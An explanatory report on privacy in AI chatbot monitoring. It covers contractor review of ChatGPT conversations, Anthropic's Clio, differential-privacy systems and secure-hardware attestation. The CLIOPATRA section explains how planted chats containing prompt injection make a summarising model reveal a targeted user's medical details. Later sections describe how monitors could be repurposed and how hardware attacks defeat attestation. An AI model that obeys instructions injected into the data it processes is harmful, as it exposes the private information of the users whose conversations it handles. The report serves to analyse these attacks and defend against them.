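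States can also sue. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that eight state attorneys general filed separate but coordinated cases against OpenAI in October 2026. The states accuse OpenAI of presenting ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. The cases show that a company's public assurances can become evidence against it, although they are not about repurposed monitoring.

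European regulators can fine companies up to €20 million or 4% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Italy's regulator fined OpenAI €15 million, €9 million of it for processing personal data without an adequate legal basis, and ordered a six-month public information campaign. OpenAI said it would appeal.

Regulators can be slow, though. Canada's federal privacy commissioner opened an investigation of OpenAI in April 2023, and three provincial commissioners joined. According to OIPC-BC, British Columbia's privacy regulator, they examined, among other things, whether the company had limited its use of personal information to an appropriate purpose. They published their report, *PIPEDA Findings #2026-002* (Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada, 2026), in May 2026. It covered GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which OpenAI had long since replaced with newer models.

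### The lawsuit over people reading ChatGPT conversations

In September 2026, *Inside ‘Project Lily’* (Cox, 2026) reported from leaked documents that OpenAI was hiring hundreds of contractors to read real ChatGPT conversations. Their job was to rate and criticise the chatbot's answers so that OpenAI could improve them, for example by making it less likely to flatter users. This work depends on the same kind of safeguards as monitoring for misuse, because strangers read private conversations under rules that the company wrote.

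OpenAI said it tries to remove personal information before the contractors see a conversation, but acknowledged that sensitive details can get through. It uses a model called Privacy Filter for this, and warns in its documentation that the model can miss uncommon identifiers. The contractors do not see usernames, but *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations* (Constantin, 2026) reports that they can see a summary of what ChatGPT remembers about the user, which sometimes indicates where the person may live.

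Two ChatGPT users filed a proposed class action within days, according to Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats*. They allege that OpenAI misled them about the privacy of their conversations and that outside companies review millions of conversations without users' consent. No court has yet ruled on these allegations.

Much may depend on what OpenAI told its users. Cox asked the company where it discloses that people may read users' chats. OpenAI did not answer before publication and later pointed to a help page. MediaPost's *OpenAI Pushes Judge To Throw Out Privacy Suit* (2026) reported that, in a different privacy suit, OpenAI has argued that the plaintiff accepted terms and a privacy policy stating that it may disclose prompts to third parties. If courts accept that argument, a broadly worded policy could defeat many claims before anyone examines what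 the contractors read.

European law may be stricter. Constantin cites a 2025 ruling by the EU's highest court that a company must tell people, when it collects their data, who will receive it, even if the recipient can't identify them. OpenAI would therefore have to tell European users about the contractors even if it removed the users' names.

Anthropic told Cox that it also uses human reviewers. Constantin adds that this applies to users who have switched the setting on, and that Anthropic removes account identifiers before the review. Google tells Gemini users that people review some saved chats.

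### How would the student find out, and what could she do?

The ChatGPT users found out from a journalist with leaked documents, and Twitter's users found out from the company. The student would probably also need a leak or a company disclosure to find out, because her chatbot would behave the same whether or not someone was reading her letter.

In Europe she could ask the provider for a copy of her data, and ask what it uses the data for and who receives it. The answer might reveal a flag or an unexpected recipient, but she would have to trust the provider to answer fully. Companies must also report security breaches to regulators, and to the people affected if the risk to them is high. That duty would probably apply if a reviewer stole her letter, but probably not if management decided to use it for advertising, because the staff who opened it would have had permission.

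If she did find out, she could seek legal remedies, but they wouldn't undo someone having read what she wrote. In Europe, she could complain to a regulator without paying for a lawyer, ask a court to stop the unlawful use, and claim compensation for financial loss or distress. In the United States, her options would depend more on which state she lived in and what the provider had promised. Some laws set damages in advance so that victims don't have to prove a financial loss. PPC Land (2026) describes a suit that accuses OpenAI of passing ChatGPT users' queries to Meta and Google through tracking code. The suit relies partly on a California law that allows $5,000 per violation.

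### What procedures do well, and how they change

Procedures allow people to use judgement. When a user describes a plan to kill someone, a trained reviewer can consider whether it is a threat or a scene from a novel and, if it is a threat, call the police within minutes. A system that let nobody read the conversation would prevent that call. If the monitor wrongly flags the student's question about bacteria, an appeal lets her explain her coursework to a person who can overturn the decision.

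Policies, contracts and staff rules can also set penalties for misconduct. An engineer who gets around an access rule can lose their job, and the company can be fined or lose customers. Encryption can make a conversation harder to read, but encryption alone carries no penalty for trying to read it.

The main weakness is that the operator can often change its own rules, at least for data it has yet to collect. Data it has already collected usually has more protection. In 2004 the FTC acted against Gateway Learning, which sold the Hooked on Phonics reading course, after the company rented out customers' information collected under a promise not to share it. Gateway had revised its privacy policy and applied the new version to the old data. The settlement barred it from doing so again without customers' consent.

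To use future conversations for a new purpose, a company may need to do little more than announce the change and treat continued use of the service as acceptance. In Europe, it must tell people about the new purpose before using their data for it and have a legal basis, such as consent or a legitimate interest that outweighs their interests. A business customer can insist on a contract that neither side can change alone, but the contract may not cover a new model.

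If the student's provider announced that it would also start searching conversations for signs of political extremism next month, the university could threaten to cancel its contract. The student could complain, or write her next letter without the chatbot.

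## Does reporting only summaries or statistics prevent repurposing?

The operator could also promise that its staff will see only summaries or statistics. An analyst would learn that about 400 people asked for help writing to politicians last month, but not that the student was one of them. Some methods of producing such reports hide individuals very well, but they protect her only from people who read the report. The operator still has her letter and can analyze it for another purpose.

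### How Clio summarises conversations

Anthropic built Clio to study how people use Claude without having employees read their conversations. It has since renamed the tool Anthropic Insights, according to Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026). Clio works in five steps:

1. A small Claude model reads each conversation and answers a question about it, such as what the user asked for. Its instructions tell it to leave out names, places and other identifying details. Anthropic calls the answer a facet. The student's might be "asked for help writing to an elected representative about university funding".
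2. Another program groups facets with similar meanings into clusters, as Brown and colleagues' monitor does with requests.
3. Clio discards any cluster with too few conversations or too few accounts.
4. A larger Claude model reads a sample of facets from each remaining cluster and writes a title and a short summary, again with instructions to leave out private details.
5. A model rates each summary for privacy from 1 to 5, and Clio removes those that fail. A score of 1 means the text could identify one person or a small group. A score of 3, which passes, means it might narrow the possibilities to a few thousand people.

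To measure how much private information remained at different stages, Anthropic had a model score the text from 5,000 conversations. About 10% of the raw conversations contained private information, compared with about 1.5% after the first step. Almost all the final cluster summaries scored 5, the most private score, while a few scored 4 and none scored lower. The scoring model was 98% accurate on 1,237 test examples, about half of which contained made-up private details.

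Clio seems to leak very little private information by accident, but Anthropic did not test what happens when someone tries to make it leak. Anthropic also gave no mathematical guarantee of privacy, explaining that such guarantees are difficult to apply to rich written descriptions.

### How safety staff get from a cluster to an account

Anthropic also uses Clio to find people who break its rules, and it turns off some of Clio's protections to do so. In these safety runs, Clio keeps small clusters and skips the final privacy check, and staff can link the results to individual accounts. Anthropic's *How does Clio analyze usage patterns while protecting user data?* calls this "a different version of Clio" and says that only a small number of authorised staff can see the results.

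These runs have helped Anthropic find abuse. In one case, Clio found a large cluster of requests from many accounts for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke the rules, but investigators concluded that the accounts were working together to produce spam, and Anthropic removed them. Other clusters led to accounts that were reselling access to Claude. Anthropic says that a person reviews suspicious clusters and that it doesn't ban anyone automatically based on a cluster alone.

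The election monitoring in 2024 was closer to the student's case. Anthropic had Claude pick out conversations related to US politics, voting or democratic participation, then ran Clio on them. Many clusters were harmless, such as explanations of the political system. Others led Anthropic to run Clio again, have staff read some conversations and, in some cases, remove accounts. Most of the election-related activity it removed involved ordinary campaigning tasks, which its rules forbade.

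If the student had been writing to a US senator, her letter would probably have matched that filter. Anthropic's rules also banned lobbying, including attempts to influence government officials, so a reviewer might have had to decide whether a letter about university funding counted as lobbying.

Anthropic published what it did, but the case shows that a tool for describing a population needs few changes to become a tool for finding people in it. Someone has to choose a filter, switch off two protections and have permission to see the accounts. Computing costs are also low. Anthropic estimated that a Clio run on 100,000 conversations costs $48.81.

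Anthropic's main protections against misuse of Clio are access controls, limits on how long it keeps data, and collecting no more than Clio needs. It also built Clio without support for analysis by location, which makes it harder to map opinion by region. These measures are sensible, but Anthropic could reverse any of them.

### CLIOPATRA

In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) tested whether an outsider could make Clio's summaries reveal one person's medical history. They built a local copy of Clio rather than attacking Anthropic's live system, and ran it on 1,000 real chats from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. They added 100 invented medical chats and attacked them one at a time. Each invented user had an age, a gender, some symptoms and one of 47 diseases. The attacker knew the user's age, gender and one symptom, as well as the list of possible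 diseases, and tried to work out which disease the user had.

The attacker plants chats that resemble the target's, so that Clio puts them in the same cluster. If Clio hides individuals by requiring at least 50 conversations per cluster, the attacker plants 49. The cluster then survives only if the target's chat joins it, so its appearance confirms that the target's chat is there. The planted chats also contain instructions aimed at the models that process them, a technique known as prompt injection. These instructions lead the summarising model to include medical details it should leave out.

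The researchers tried this attack on copies of Clio built with four families of AI models. In the most widely quoted result, from the Chinese Qwen models, the attacker named a disease for 65 of the 100 targets and was right 98.4% of the time. With Claude models, for which Anthropic had designed Clio's instructions, the attacker named a disease for 17 targets and was right about all of them. Someone guessing from the age, gender and symptom alone would have been right about four of those 17.

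Larger collections of chats gave more protection. With Claude models and an attacker who knew five symptoms, the share of targets exposed fell from 26% among 1,000 chats to 8% among 10,000 and 2% among 100,000. Even at 2%, the attacker was still right every time, and 2% of a large group of patients is many people.

When the researchers ran Clio's final privacy check on 163 summaries that had exposed a disease, it rejected none and gave more than half the top score. The checking model's explanations were that the summaries contained no names and that age and gender are common details. This is compatible with the 98% accuracy Anthropic measured, because a checker can be good at spotting names and addresses and still miss a combination of ordinary facts that identifies someone to a reader who already knows a few of those facts.

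The study has limits. The patients were invented, and a real Clio run may cover hundreds of thousands of conversations. The researchers also used a newer summarising model because Anthropic had retired the original. One of them, Peter Kairouz, works at Google and helped develop the two Google alternatives to Clio described below.

### The pilot, the audit and the reply

Annamalai and colleagues reported the weakness to Anthropic. The company acknowledged the general risk and commented on how feasible the attack would be in practice. It said it was exploring better filters for sensitive content and tighter limits on access to Clio.

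In August 2026, Anthropic announced a pilot that gave some outsiders more access to Clio's results. Teams at Stanford, Oxford and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, each designed a study of about 250,000 conversations. They wrote the questions but received only cluster descriptions and tallies. Anthropic's staff checked every cluster description before the teams received it, and edited or removed 1.8% to 3.3% of the clusters in each study. Anthropic then published the results the teams had received.

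Anthropic also commissioned an audit, which it describes in its *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026). Privacy specialists at Imperial College London had two weeks to identify users from the clusters and could not identify any. They did link one cluster to a popular open-source project, because the description had kept some of its distinctive wording. Anthropic now plans to substantially raise the minimum number of users per cluster.

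The auditors worked on finished results, so they could not plant conversations as the CLIOPATRA attacker did. Anthropic considered such an attack and judged it far too difficult to be worth the reward. The attacker would not know the researchers' question or the sample dates in advance. The planted chats would also have to survive random sampling, end up in the same cluster, and get past both automated and human review.

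Sampling is probably the biggest obstacle. If a study used one conversation in every thousand, an attacker would have to plant about 49,000 chats to expect 49 of them in the sample. The target's own chat would still have a 999 in 1,000 chance of being left out, which the attacker could not change.

In the CLIOPATRA paper, Annamalai and colleagues reply that the pilot creates new potential attackers. A researcher who helped design a study, or an acquaintance of that researcher, might know enough about it to plant suitable conversations. Anthropic had considered malicious researchers and people who plant conversations, but as separate threats. Annamalai and colleagues also argue that sending a service huge numbers of conversations is less impractical than it sounds, citing Anthropic's report on misuse.

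Anthropic is probably right that an attack on a chosen person in the pilot would have failed. But its argument depends on the sample size, the secrecy of the dates and the care of the reviewers, all of which could change in the next study. The student also can't learn anything about Anthropic itself from the audit, because the company's threat model, the list of dangers the auditors tested against, excludes its internal use of Clio and its general handling of user data.

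### What differential privacy guarantees

Anthropic had to judge which attacks were likely. Differential privacy does not require that judgement because it limits how much anyone can learn about one person from a published result, whatever else they know.

Imagine two collections of conversations that are identical except that one includes the student's letter. A program that publishes results satisfies (ε, δ)-differential privacy if, for every possible set of results E:

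Pr[result is in E, with her letter] ≤ e^ε × Pr[result is in E, without her letter] + δ

The same must hold with the two collections swapped, and for every other conversation. The number e is about 2.718. The parameter ε (epsilon) limits how much one conversation can affect the result, and a smaller ε gives more privacy. The parameter δ (delta) is a small allowance for rare cases in which that limit fails.

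Suppose a university official thinks there is a 10% chance, or odds of 1 to 9, that her letter is in the collection. If ε is 1 and δ is close to 0, the published result can multiply those odds by at most 2.718. The new odds are at most 2.718 to 9, a probability of about 23%. This limit would hold even if the official had planted every other conversation in the collection.

Programs usually achieve this by adding random noise. If 400 people wrote to politicians, the program might publish 398 or 401. With a standard kind of noise and an ε of 1, the published number is within 3 of the true one about 97% of the time.

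That accuracy makes differential privacy useful, but it also means the method does not protect groups. A government could learn almost exactly how many people in a region were complaining about the government and, without knowing any of their names, send more police there.

The limit also makes differential privacy unsuitable for catching individual offenders, because a result that hides whether any one person is in the data also hides an offender. Suppose a monitor with an ε of 1 gives a false alarm 1% of the time when nobody is asking about bioweapons. If one person then asks about them in a single conversation, the monitor can raise the alarm at most 2.7% of the time, ignoring δ. Operators can use differential privacy to study how people use a service, but they need another method to enforce its rules.

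The privacy loss also adds up. Five reports on the same data with an ε of 1 each have a total ε of 5, and the official's 10% suspicion could then rise to 94%. The same applies if the guarantee covers one conversation at a time and the student had five.

### Urania

*URANIA* (Liu, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) applied differential privacy to summaries like Clio's. Like Clio, the system, developed at Google, has a model summarise each conversation and then groups similar ones. But it adds noise when it chooses the cluster centres and when it counts the conversations in each cluster, and it drops any cluster whose noisy count is too low.

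A model then picks up to five keywords from a fixed list of about 200 for each conversation in a sample. Urania counts how often each keyword appears in a cluster, adds noise to the counts and keeps the most common keywords. Another model writes the summary from these keywords, without access to the conversations or facets, so a planted chat cannot make it copy out someone's medical history.

Liu and colleagues compared Urania with a simplified version of Clio on a public set of chatbot conversations. At the loosest privacy setting, Urania's summaries covered about 72% of the topics that the simplified Clio found. At the strictest, they covered about 8%, and the number of clusters had fallen from around 3,700 to 300. The researchers could not tell which topics disappeared first, but suspected that some kinds of conversation lost more coverage than others, which would be a serious problem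 for a team looking for unusual misuse.

An AI judge preferred Urania's remaining summaries to the simplified Clio's between 62% and 70% of the time. But when the judge rated each summary on its own from 1 to 5, both systems scored poorly, averaging below 1.4.

Annamalai and colleagues also tried their attack on Urania, using much weaker privacy settings than a real service should choose. Noise still helped with Claude models. When the attacker named a disease, it was right 48% of the time at an ε of 25 and 65% at an ε of 50, compared with 100% for Clio. With Qwen models and an ε of 50, the attacker was right every time.

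Strong privacy distorts results less in larger collections, because the same amount of noise matters less in a bigger count. Tucker-Ray, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses*, used Urania to study 2.1 million conversations in which people created or edited images with Google's Gemini. They reported on roughly 800 clusters and kept the total ε for all their statistics at or below 0.04. At that level, a 10% suspicion could rise to only about 10.4%, again ignoring δ.

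The Google team did this without looking at any image or individual prompt. It also had a model answer 21 yes-or-no questions about the conversations, such as whether the user wanted to remove people from a picture. The same method could count how many users asked for images mocking a politician, with the same privacy guarantee. Google still had the 2.1 million conversations. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that Urania does not address the risks of collecting everyone's data in one place.

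### Provably Private Insights

Google's Provably Private Insights is meant to keep the raw data from the operator as well. *Toward provably private analytics and insights into GenAI use* (Cheu, Lagzdin and colleagues, 2025) describes how it analyses transcripts from Recorder, an app that records and transcribes speech on Pixel phones.

The phone encrypts each transcript before uploading it and attaches an access policy, which lists the programs that may process it and the privacy limits they must apply. A key service running in a trusted execution environment (TEE) gives the decryption key only to those programs, which also run in TEEs. A small Google model called Gemma then reads each transcript there and assigns it to a category, such as "reminder" or "business meeting". The system counts the transcripts in each category, adds noise and releases only the noisy counts. The phone uploads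 nothing until it confirms that Google has entered the policy and the key service's software in a transparency log, which outsiders can inspect.

Cheu and colleagues treat Google as a possible attacker. In one of their examples, a user called Alice may or may not have a recording in an "embarrassing" category. The system chooses some settings automatically from the data, including how many categories one upload may count towards. A dishonest operator could mix Alice's upload with 99 fake ones, chosen so that this setting depended on hers alone, and so learn whether she had such a recording. The researchers blocked this by adding noise to the choice of settings too. The attack resembles CLIOPATRA, except that here the operator would plant the data.

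The system still relies on the chipmaker not colluding with Google, and it does not yet prevent leaks through clues such as how long a program takes to run. Google also can't prove to outsiders that it deletes uploads on time. Tandon adds in *Towards Provably Private Insights into GenAI Use* that the system runs only on ordinary processors, with a fairly small model and batches of up to about 100,000 inputs. A batch that size is a small fraction of a popular chatbot's traffic.

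The most important gap for repurposing is that the access policy doesn't fix the question the model answers, although it does fix ε, δ and how many times the system may use an upload. Cheu and colleagues left the question out because the mathematical guarantee holds whatever the question is. Tandon's slides summarize this as "Any prompt in" and "DP Histogram out", meaning a differentially private set of counts.

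Google could therefore replace "What is this recording about?" with "Does the speaker criticise the government?" without changing the policy that phones check. The answer would be a noisy count without names. That would protect each speaker from exposure, but the speakers would not know that the subject of the monitoring had changed.

### Who chooses ε?

The operator usually chooses ε, as it chooses Clio's minimum cluster size. The table ignores δ and shows how far a 10% suspicion could rise at some of the settings that Google's researchers and the CLIOPATRA team used. The Recorder figure covers everything from one user, while the others cover a single conversation.

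| Use | Total ε | Highest that a 10% suspicion could rise |
|---|---|---|
| Study of Gemini image conversations | 0.04 | 10.4% |
| Discovering categories in Recorder | 1 | 23% |
| Urania, strictest setting tested | 5 | 94% |
| Urania, loosest setting tested | 17 | Over 99.99% |
| Urania in the CLIOPATRA test, stricter setting | 25 | Over 99.99% |

The Urania totals are sums of the ε values that Liu and colleagues allowed for each stage, including building the keyword list. They labelled the setting with a total of 5 "high privacy". These percentages are upper limits, and real attacks often fall short of them, as the 48% result at an ε of 25 shows. Still, an operator could truthfully advertise "differential privacy" at a setting that guarantees almost no privacy, so a user needs to know the ε and whether it covers one conversation or everything she has written.

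She also needs a way to check it. In Provably Private Insights, ε is part of the public access policy, so an outsider could notice if Google raised it. An operator that runs Urania on its own servers can publish a value of ε, but outsiders have to trust that it used that value and ran no further queries in private.

### The conversations behind the report

Provably Private Insights works for Recorder because the phone can encrypt a transcript before Google sees it. A chatbot's operator, however, has to decrypt the student's letter and may keep a copy in its logs. Running the analysis in a TEE would protect the copy inside the TEE, but not any copy in the logs.

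The CLIOPATRA attacker needed 49 planted chats and some luck to learn one fact about one person, but an employee with access to the logs could find the student's letter with a simple text search. The operator could run that search even if the statistics it published about chatbot use were perfectly private.

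## Can secure hardware prove what a monitoring system does?

Secure hardware can prove which program is reading the student's letter. If no other program ever sees the letter in readable form, an employee with access to the logs has nothing to search. But the hardware can't prove that the program is harmless, and it can't rule out a second copy of the letter on another machine.

The secure hardware is a trusted execution environment (TEE), the isolated part of a computer that Google uses to analyse Recorder transcripts. Operators use TEEs because models run very slowly on encrypted text, so in practice they need the unencrypted prompt. *OpenPcc* (2026), which presents an open design for private AI services, cites a system that produces about 0.2 tokens, or word fragments, per second from encrypted text. At that speed, a 400-word letter would take about 45 minutes.

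### How a TEE proves what it is running

Suppose the student's provider runs its model in a TEE. Her letter would reach the model in five steps:

1. The server's processor encrypts everything the TEE writes to memory, using a key that stays inside the processor. The server's operating system can still move the data around, but it sees only scrambled text. The processor also disables the debugging tools that would let someone watch the program run.
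2. As the TEE starts, the processor measures the software it loads. A measurement is a hash, so changing one character of the software changes the measurement.
3. The processor produces an attestation, a signed report that contains the measurement and the version of the chip's own internal software, or firmware. The signing key depends on a secret that the manufacturer built into that particular chip.
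4. The student's app checks the signature against the manufacturer's certificates, then compares the measurement with a list of versions it accepts.
5. If both checks succeed, the app encrypts her letter with a key that it shares only with that TEE, and sends it.

The measurement usually covers several pieces of software, from the startup code to the AI program. The processor adds them one at a time:

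new measurement = hash(old measurement, hash of the next piece)

Altering an early piece therefore changes every later result, and nobody can feasibly find another piece that restores the expected result. The manufacturer's certificates matter because anyone can compute a hash. Without them, as Gloria Z notes, the app could verify only that some key had signed the report.

*Mind the Trust Gap* (Biderman, Narayan and Ré, 2025) describes a version of this exchange for Nvidia's H100, a chip widely used for AI. The user's computer and the TEE first agree on a temporary key. The TEE then proves that it is a genuine H100 in its confidential mode, and the two exchange encrypted, signed messages. Each message contains a number used only once, which stops an attacker from resending a recorded message.

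The attestation needs similar protection. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) describes the security firm's audit of Meta's system for running AI on WhatsApp messages. Before the audit, Meta's attestations contained nothing unique to a connection, so an attacker who broke into one TEE once could have copied its attestation and keys, set up a fake server anywhere and received users' messages indefinitely. Meta fixed this by including a random number from the user's connection in every attestation.

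Large AI models add a difficulty because they run mainly on graphics processors (GPUs), which have their own memory. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) describes two ways to handle this. The GPU can decrypt the user's text itself, so that the main processor only passes along data it can't read. Or the main processor can decrypt the text in its own TEE and encrypt it again for the GPU, but then the user has to trust both chips. The largest models need many GPUs, and the connections between them need protection too.

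A TEE can also decrypt data encrypted earlier if a key service releases the key to it, as in Google's Recorder system. Whoever writes the key service's rules decides which programs may read the data, and so becomes a trusted party.

### What has to be public?

The app's check depends on its list of accepted measurements. If the provider adds a spying program's measurement to the list, the app will accept that program and send the letter. Outsiders can rely on the check only if the provider publishes the list and the software behind each entry, as source code or at least as the finished program. They also need a way to confirm that the published code produces the listed measurement, and a public log to confirm that everyone's app uses the same list. Finally, they need to see the code that does the checking, because an app that skipped the check would seem to work normally.

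Few people will examine an attestation themselves, but business customers can do more. Cohere's *Remote Attestation* describes how this works for the company's private AI service. If the service runs on AMD chips, a program on the customer's side examines the evidence directly. If it runs on Intel chips, the customer relies on Intel Trust Authority, a service run by Intel, to examine the evidence, and so depends on Intel both to make the chip and to verify it. The AMD arrangement avoids this, but Cohere supplies the checking program.

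*Security Assessment of Intel TDX with support for Live Migration* (Swidowski, Moghimi et al., 2026), a review of Intel's TEE technology by Google staff, notes that customers can delegate verification but must still decide for themselves whether to trust the result. The student's university would probably make that decision for her.

### Where does readable text first appear?

A TEE starts protecting the letter only once it is decrypted inside the TEE. If the student's laptop encrypts the letter so that only the TEE can decrypt it, the provider's other servers handle only the encrypted text. The provider then has no readable copy to log unless the software in the TEE sends one out.

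In most online services, an ordinary server decrypts the letter before sending it to the model. The provider could then move the letter into a TEE, run its monitor there and encrypt the logs with the university's key. Even if all of that worked as described, the ordinary server could already have saved a copy. The TEE's attestation covers only the software inside the TEE, so it can't show whether the server did this.

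Readable text can also leak when software inside the TEE sends it elsewhere. Gloria Z gives the example of someone who runs an AI assistant in a TEE on Amazon's cloud and verifies every line of its software. The assistant gets its answers by sending prompts to Claude, so Anthropic receives the prompts. The data leaves the protected area even though the hardware is working properly and the assistant is doing what its owner designed it to do.

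Where the monitor runs matters for the same reason. If a classifier reads the letter on an ordinary server before the model receives it in a TEE, the people running the monitor can still read the letter. An operator could truthfully advertise that its model can't reveal users' conversations while its monitor records all of them.

Even when the student's letter is encrypted on her own device, the provider's app or web page handles the text before encrypting it. Researchers can examine an app that everyone downloads, but a web page is harder to check because the provider's server sends it again each time it loads and could send one user a different version.

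*Private AI clouds are the future of inference* quotes OpenAI as saying that its long-term plans include encrypting ChatGPT messages on users' devices, so that even the company can't read them. Until it does, ChatGPT conversations become readable on its servers.

### What can outsiders check in today's services?

Apple launched Private Cloud Compute in 2024 for AI requests too demanding for an iPhone or a Mac. The device first checks that particular servers run software listed in a public log, and only then encrypts the request for those servers. Apple publishes the compiled software for every version it deploys, along with the source code of some security-critical parts. The servers are designed to keep nothing after they answer. Apart from the answer, they can send out only logs and performance data in formats that Apple approved in advance.

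Meta built WhatsApp's Private Processing, which uses AMD processors and Nvidia GPUs, for optional features such as message summaries. *The Day the Provider Stopped Reading Your Chats* (2026) describes Incognito Chat, a newer feature on the same system that lets people exchange text with Meta's chatbot without Meta's administrators being able to read it. Meta has also announced Side Chat, which will let users ask the chatbot for private help with an existing WhatsApp conversation.

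Trail of Bits found 28 problems in Private Processing before its launch, eight of them serious. For example, an insider could have used configuration files to add spying code without changing the measurement. Meta fully fixed 16 before launch, partly fixed four and left eight minor ones unfixed. Outsiders can read the audit report, and Meta publishes the identities of approved servers in external logs. Outsiders still can't fully reproduce Meta's software from its source code, although Trail of Bits reports progress.

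Google announced Private AI Compute in November 2025 to run its Gemini models for features on phones and other devices. *OpenPcc* finds the system's privacy guarantees difficult to verify because the software is closed. NCC Group, a security firm that reviewed the design for Google, concluded that it strongly limits exposure of users' data unless Google as an organisation decides to expose it. The design is therefore a strong safeguard against a rogue employee but a much weaker one against repurposing that Google's management has approved.

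OpenAI's Private Inference is the newest of these services. Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI Starts Testing Private Inference* that the company introduced it on 29 September 2026 and began testing it with a small group of business customers on 25 November. Prompts and responses stay encrypted except inside isolated hardware, and OpenAI says that outsiders can verify its security. The service is still in alpha, and 凤凰网's *OpenAI测试私密推理功能* (2026) reports that OpenAI has not announced a price. Faisal expects the main test to be whether the verification holds up when security researchers examine it.

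These companies have published much more about keeping text private than about looking for misuse inside the TEE. OpenAI has explained the most. Its Private Safety Processing, which accompanies Private Inference, sends OpenAI only the category and severity of a problem. The customer gets the full alert and can choose to share the underlying conversation. But when OpenAI previewed the system in August, it did not say whether the automated checks would run in a TEE or where the customer's text would first become readable.

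| Service | What outsiders can check | Is misuse monitoring inside the TEE? | What leaves the TEE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apple Private Cloud Compute | Finished software for each version in service, and some source code | Apple has published little about monitoring | Answers, plus logs and performance data in approved formats |
| WhatsApp Private Processing and Incognito Chat | Audit report and lists of approved servers | Meta has published little about monitoring | Answers, plus restricted error logs |
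| Google Private AI Compute | Google's design documents and the NCC Group review | Google has published little about monitoring | Answers; the closed software makes other outputs hard to check |
| OpenAI Private Inference, in pilot | OpenAI promises independent verification | OpenAI did not say in its August preview | Answers, plus a category and severity if the safety system is used |

If Apple, Meta or Google wants to detect misuse by reading what people write in these services, it has to run the monitor in the TEE or on the user's device, because the text isn't readable anywhere else. *Private AI clouds are the future of inference* lists abuse monitoring systems among the things users must still trust, along with hardware manufacturers and outside network operators.

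### Can a verified program still spy?

Attestation identifies a program, but it doesn't show whether the program is trustworthy. Somebody has to investigate that separately.

Reading the source code can reveal some of what a monitoring system does. A researcher can see whether the program writes prompts to disk or sends them to another server. For this reason, Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend letting data owners trace their data through the program. If data owners can't do this, they have to trust the company that supplies the model as well as the company that runs the hardware.

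A monitor is harder to inspect than a program that only stores files, because an AI classifier decides using billions of numbers that nobody can read like ordinary code. A measurement can prove that the numbers haven't changed since an outside tester examined them. But the tester has to learn what the classifier flags by trying examples, and might never try some kinds of text, such as a letter about university funding.

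Monitors that follow a written policy are easier to understand, as long as the measurement includes the policy. If the provider builds the policy into the measured software, replacing "bioweapon synthesis" with "political affiliation" changes the measurement. The student's app would then refuse to send her letter until someone added the new version to the app's list. If the monitor loads its policy later from a separate file, the provider can change the policy without changing the measurement. Google's Recorder system has this gap because it fixes the privacy limits but not the question asked about the data. Signing the policy in advance would help only if the measured software rejected any other policy.

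Limiting what leaves the TEE also makes it harder to leak a user's text, but a dishonest program could still reveal the topic. Suppose a monitor can report ten categories of misuse at four levels of severity. Each signal then has 40 possible values, far too few to contain the text of a letter. A dishonest program would need hundreds of signals to spell the letter out, and someone would probably notice. But if one of the ten categories secretly means politics, the provider can learn from a single signal that the student wrote about it.

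### Attacks through the memory slots

The guarantees described so far depend on the chip working as its manufacturer claims. In 2025 researchers published three attacks that someone with physical access to a server can carry out. Each uses an interposer, a small device placed between a memory module and its slot.

Two of the attacks exploit a weakness in how current Intel and AMD server chips encrypt memory. *TEE Anchor* (2026) explains that the same data at the same address always produces the same scrambled text unless the encryption key changes. Suppose a monitor stores "yes" at a certain address when it flags a conversation and "no" when it doesn't. Someone watching the memory can't read either word, but can see which of two scrambled patterns appears. With enough such observations, an attacker can work out much more valuable secrets, including keys.

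| Attack | TEEs it defeated | Approximate equipment cost | Manufacturers' response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | Intel SGX and AMD SEV-SNP, with older DDR4 memory | $50 | Outside the protection they promise; AMD plans no fix |
| WireTap | Intel SGX, with DDR4 memory | Under $1,000 | Outside the protection Intel promises |
| TEE.fail | Intel SGX and TDX and AMD SEV-SNP, with newer DDR5 memory; also Nvidia's GPU protection, through stolen keys | Under $1,000 | Neither Intel nor AMD plans a fix |

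Unlike TEE.fail, Battering RAM makes several memory addresses lead to the same physical location, then uses this overlap to extract secrets. AMD explains in *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing* that it won't fix this kind of attack because its published threat model excludes it. SC Media reports that both manufacturers made the same decision about TEE.fail.

TEE.fail is probably the most damaging of the three because it lets an attacker steal the key that signs attestations, even from a fully updated machine. According to The Hacker News (2025), the researchers also used stolen keys to run AI programs with no TEE protection while still passing Nvidia's checks. An operator could do the same to read every conversation on an ordinary server while users' apps reported that the server had passed its checks. Schneier (2025) notes in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* that the attack takes about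 three minutes, although the attacker must also have compromised the core of the server's operating system.

A fix would require new hardware. An older, consumer version of Intel's technology resisted these attacks because its encryption varied with every write to memory, but Intel discontinued it, partly because it was slow. *TEE Anchor* therefore considers it unrealistic to wait for a robust hardware fix. In September 2026, The Hacker News reported another attack, DDRop, which breaks Intel's and AMD's protection by silently discarding data that the server tries to write to memory.

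*TEE Anchor* adds that servers in well-guarded data centres resist physical attacks better, because the attacker has to reach the machine. Guards offer less protection against repurposing, because the attacker may be the operator, which employs them and also controls the operating system. Renting servers from a separate cloud company helps, since the operator would then need that company's cooperation to insert the device.

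Hiding who sent each request also makes physical attacks less useful for targeting one person. Apple, Meta and Google pass requests through relays that conceal the user's network address. If an operator had compromised ten of its 10,000 servers and couldn't choose which server handled a request, the student's letter would have a 0.1% chance of reaching a compromised one. If the operator knew which request was hers and could choose the server, compromising one would be enough. The operator of a business service has to know which customer to bill, so it may find this protection harder to offer.

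### Attacks by software alone

An operator can sometimes attack secure hardware without physical access to the server. In January 2026, researchers at the CISPA Helmholtz Center in Germany disclosed StackWarp, an attack that affects five generations of AMD processors. According to SecurityWeek's *New ‘StackWarp’ Attack Threatens Confidential VMs on AMD Processors*, StackWarp lets an attacker run code inside protected virtual machines, the type of TEE that WhatsApp uses.

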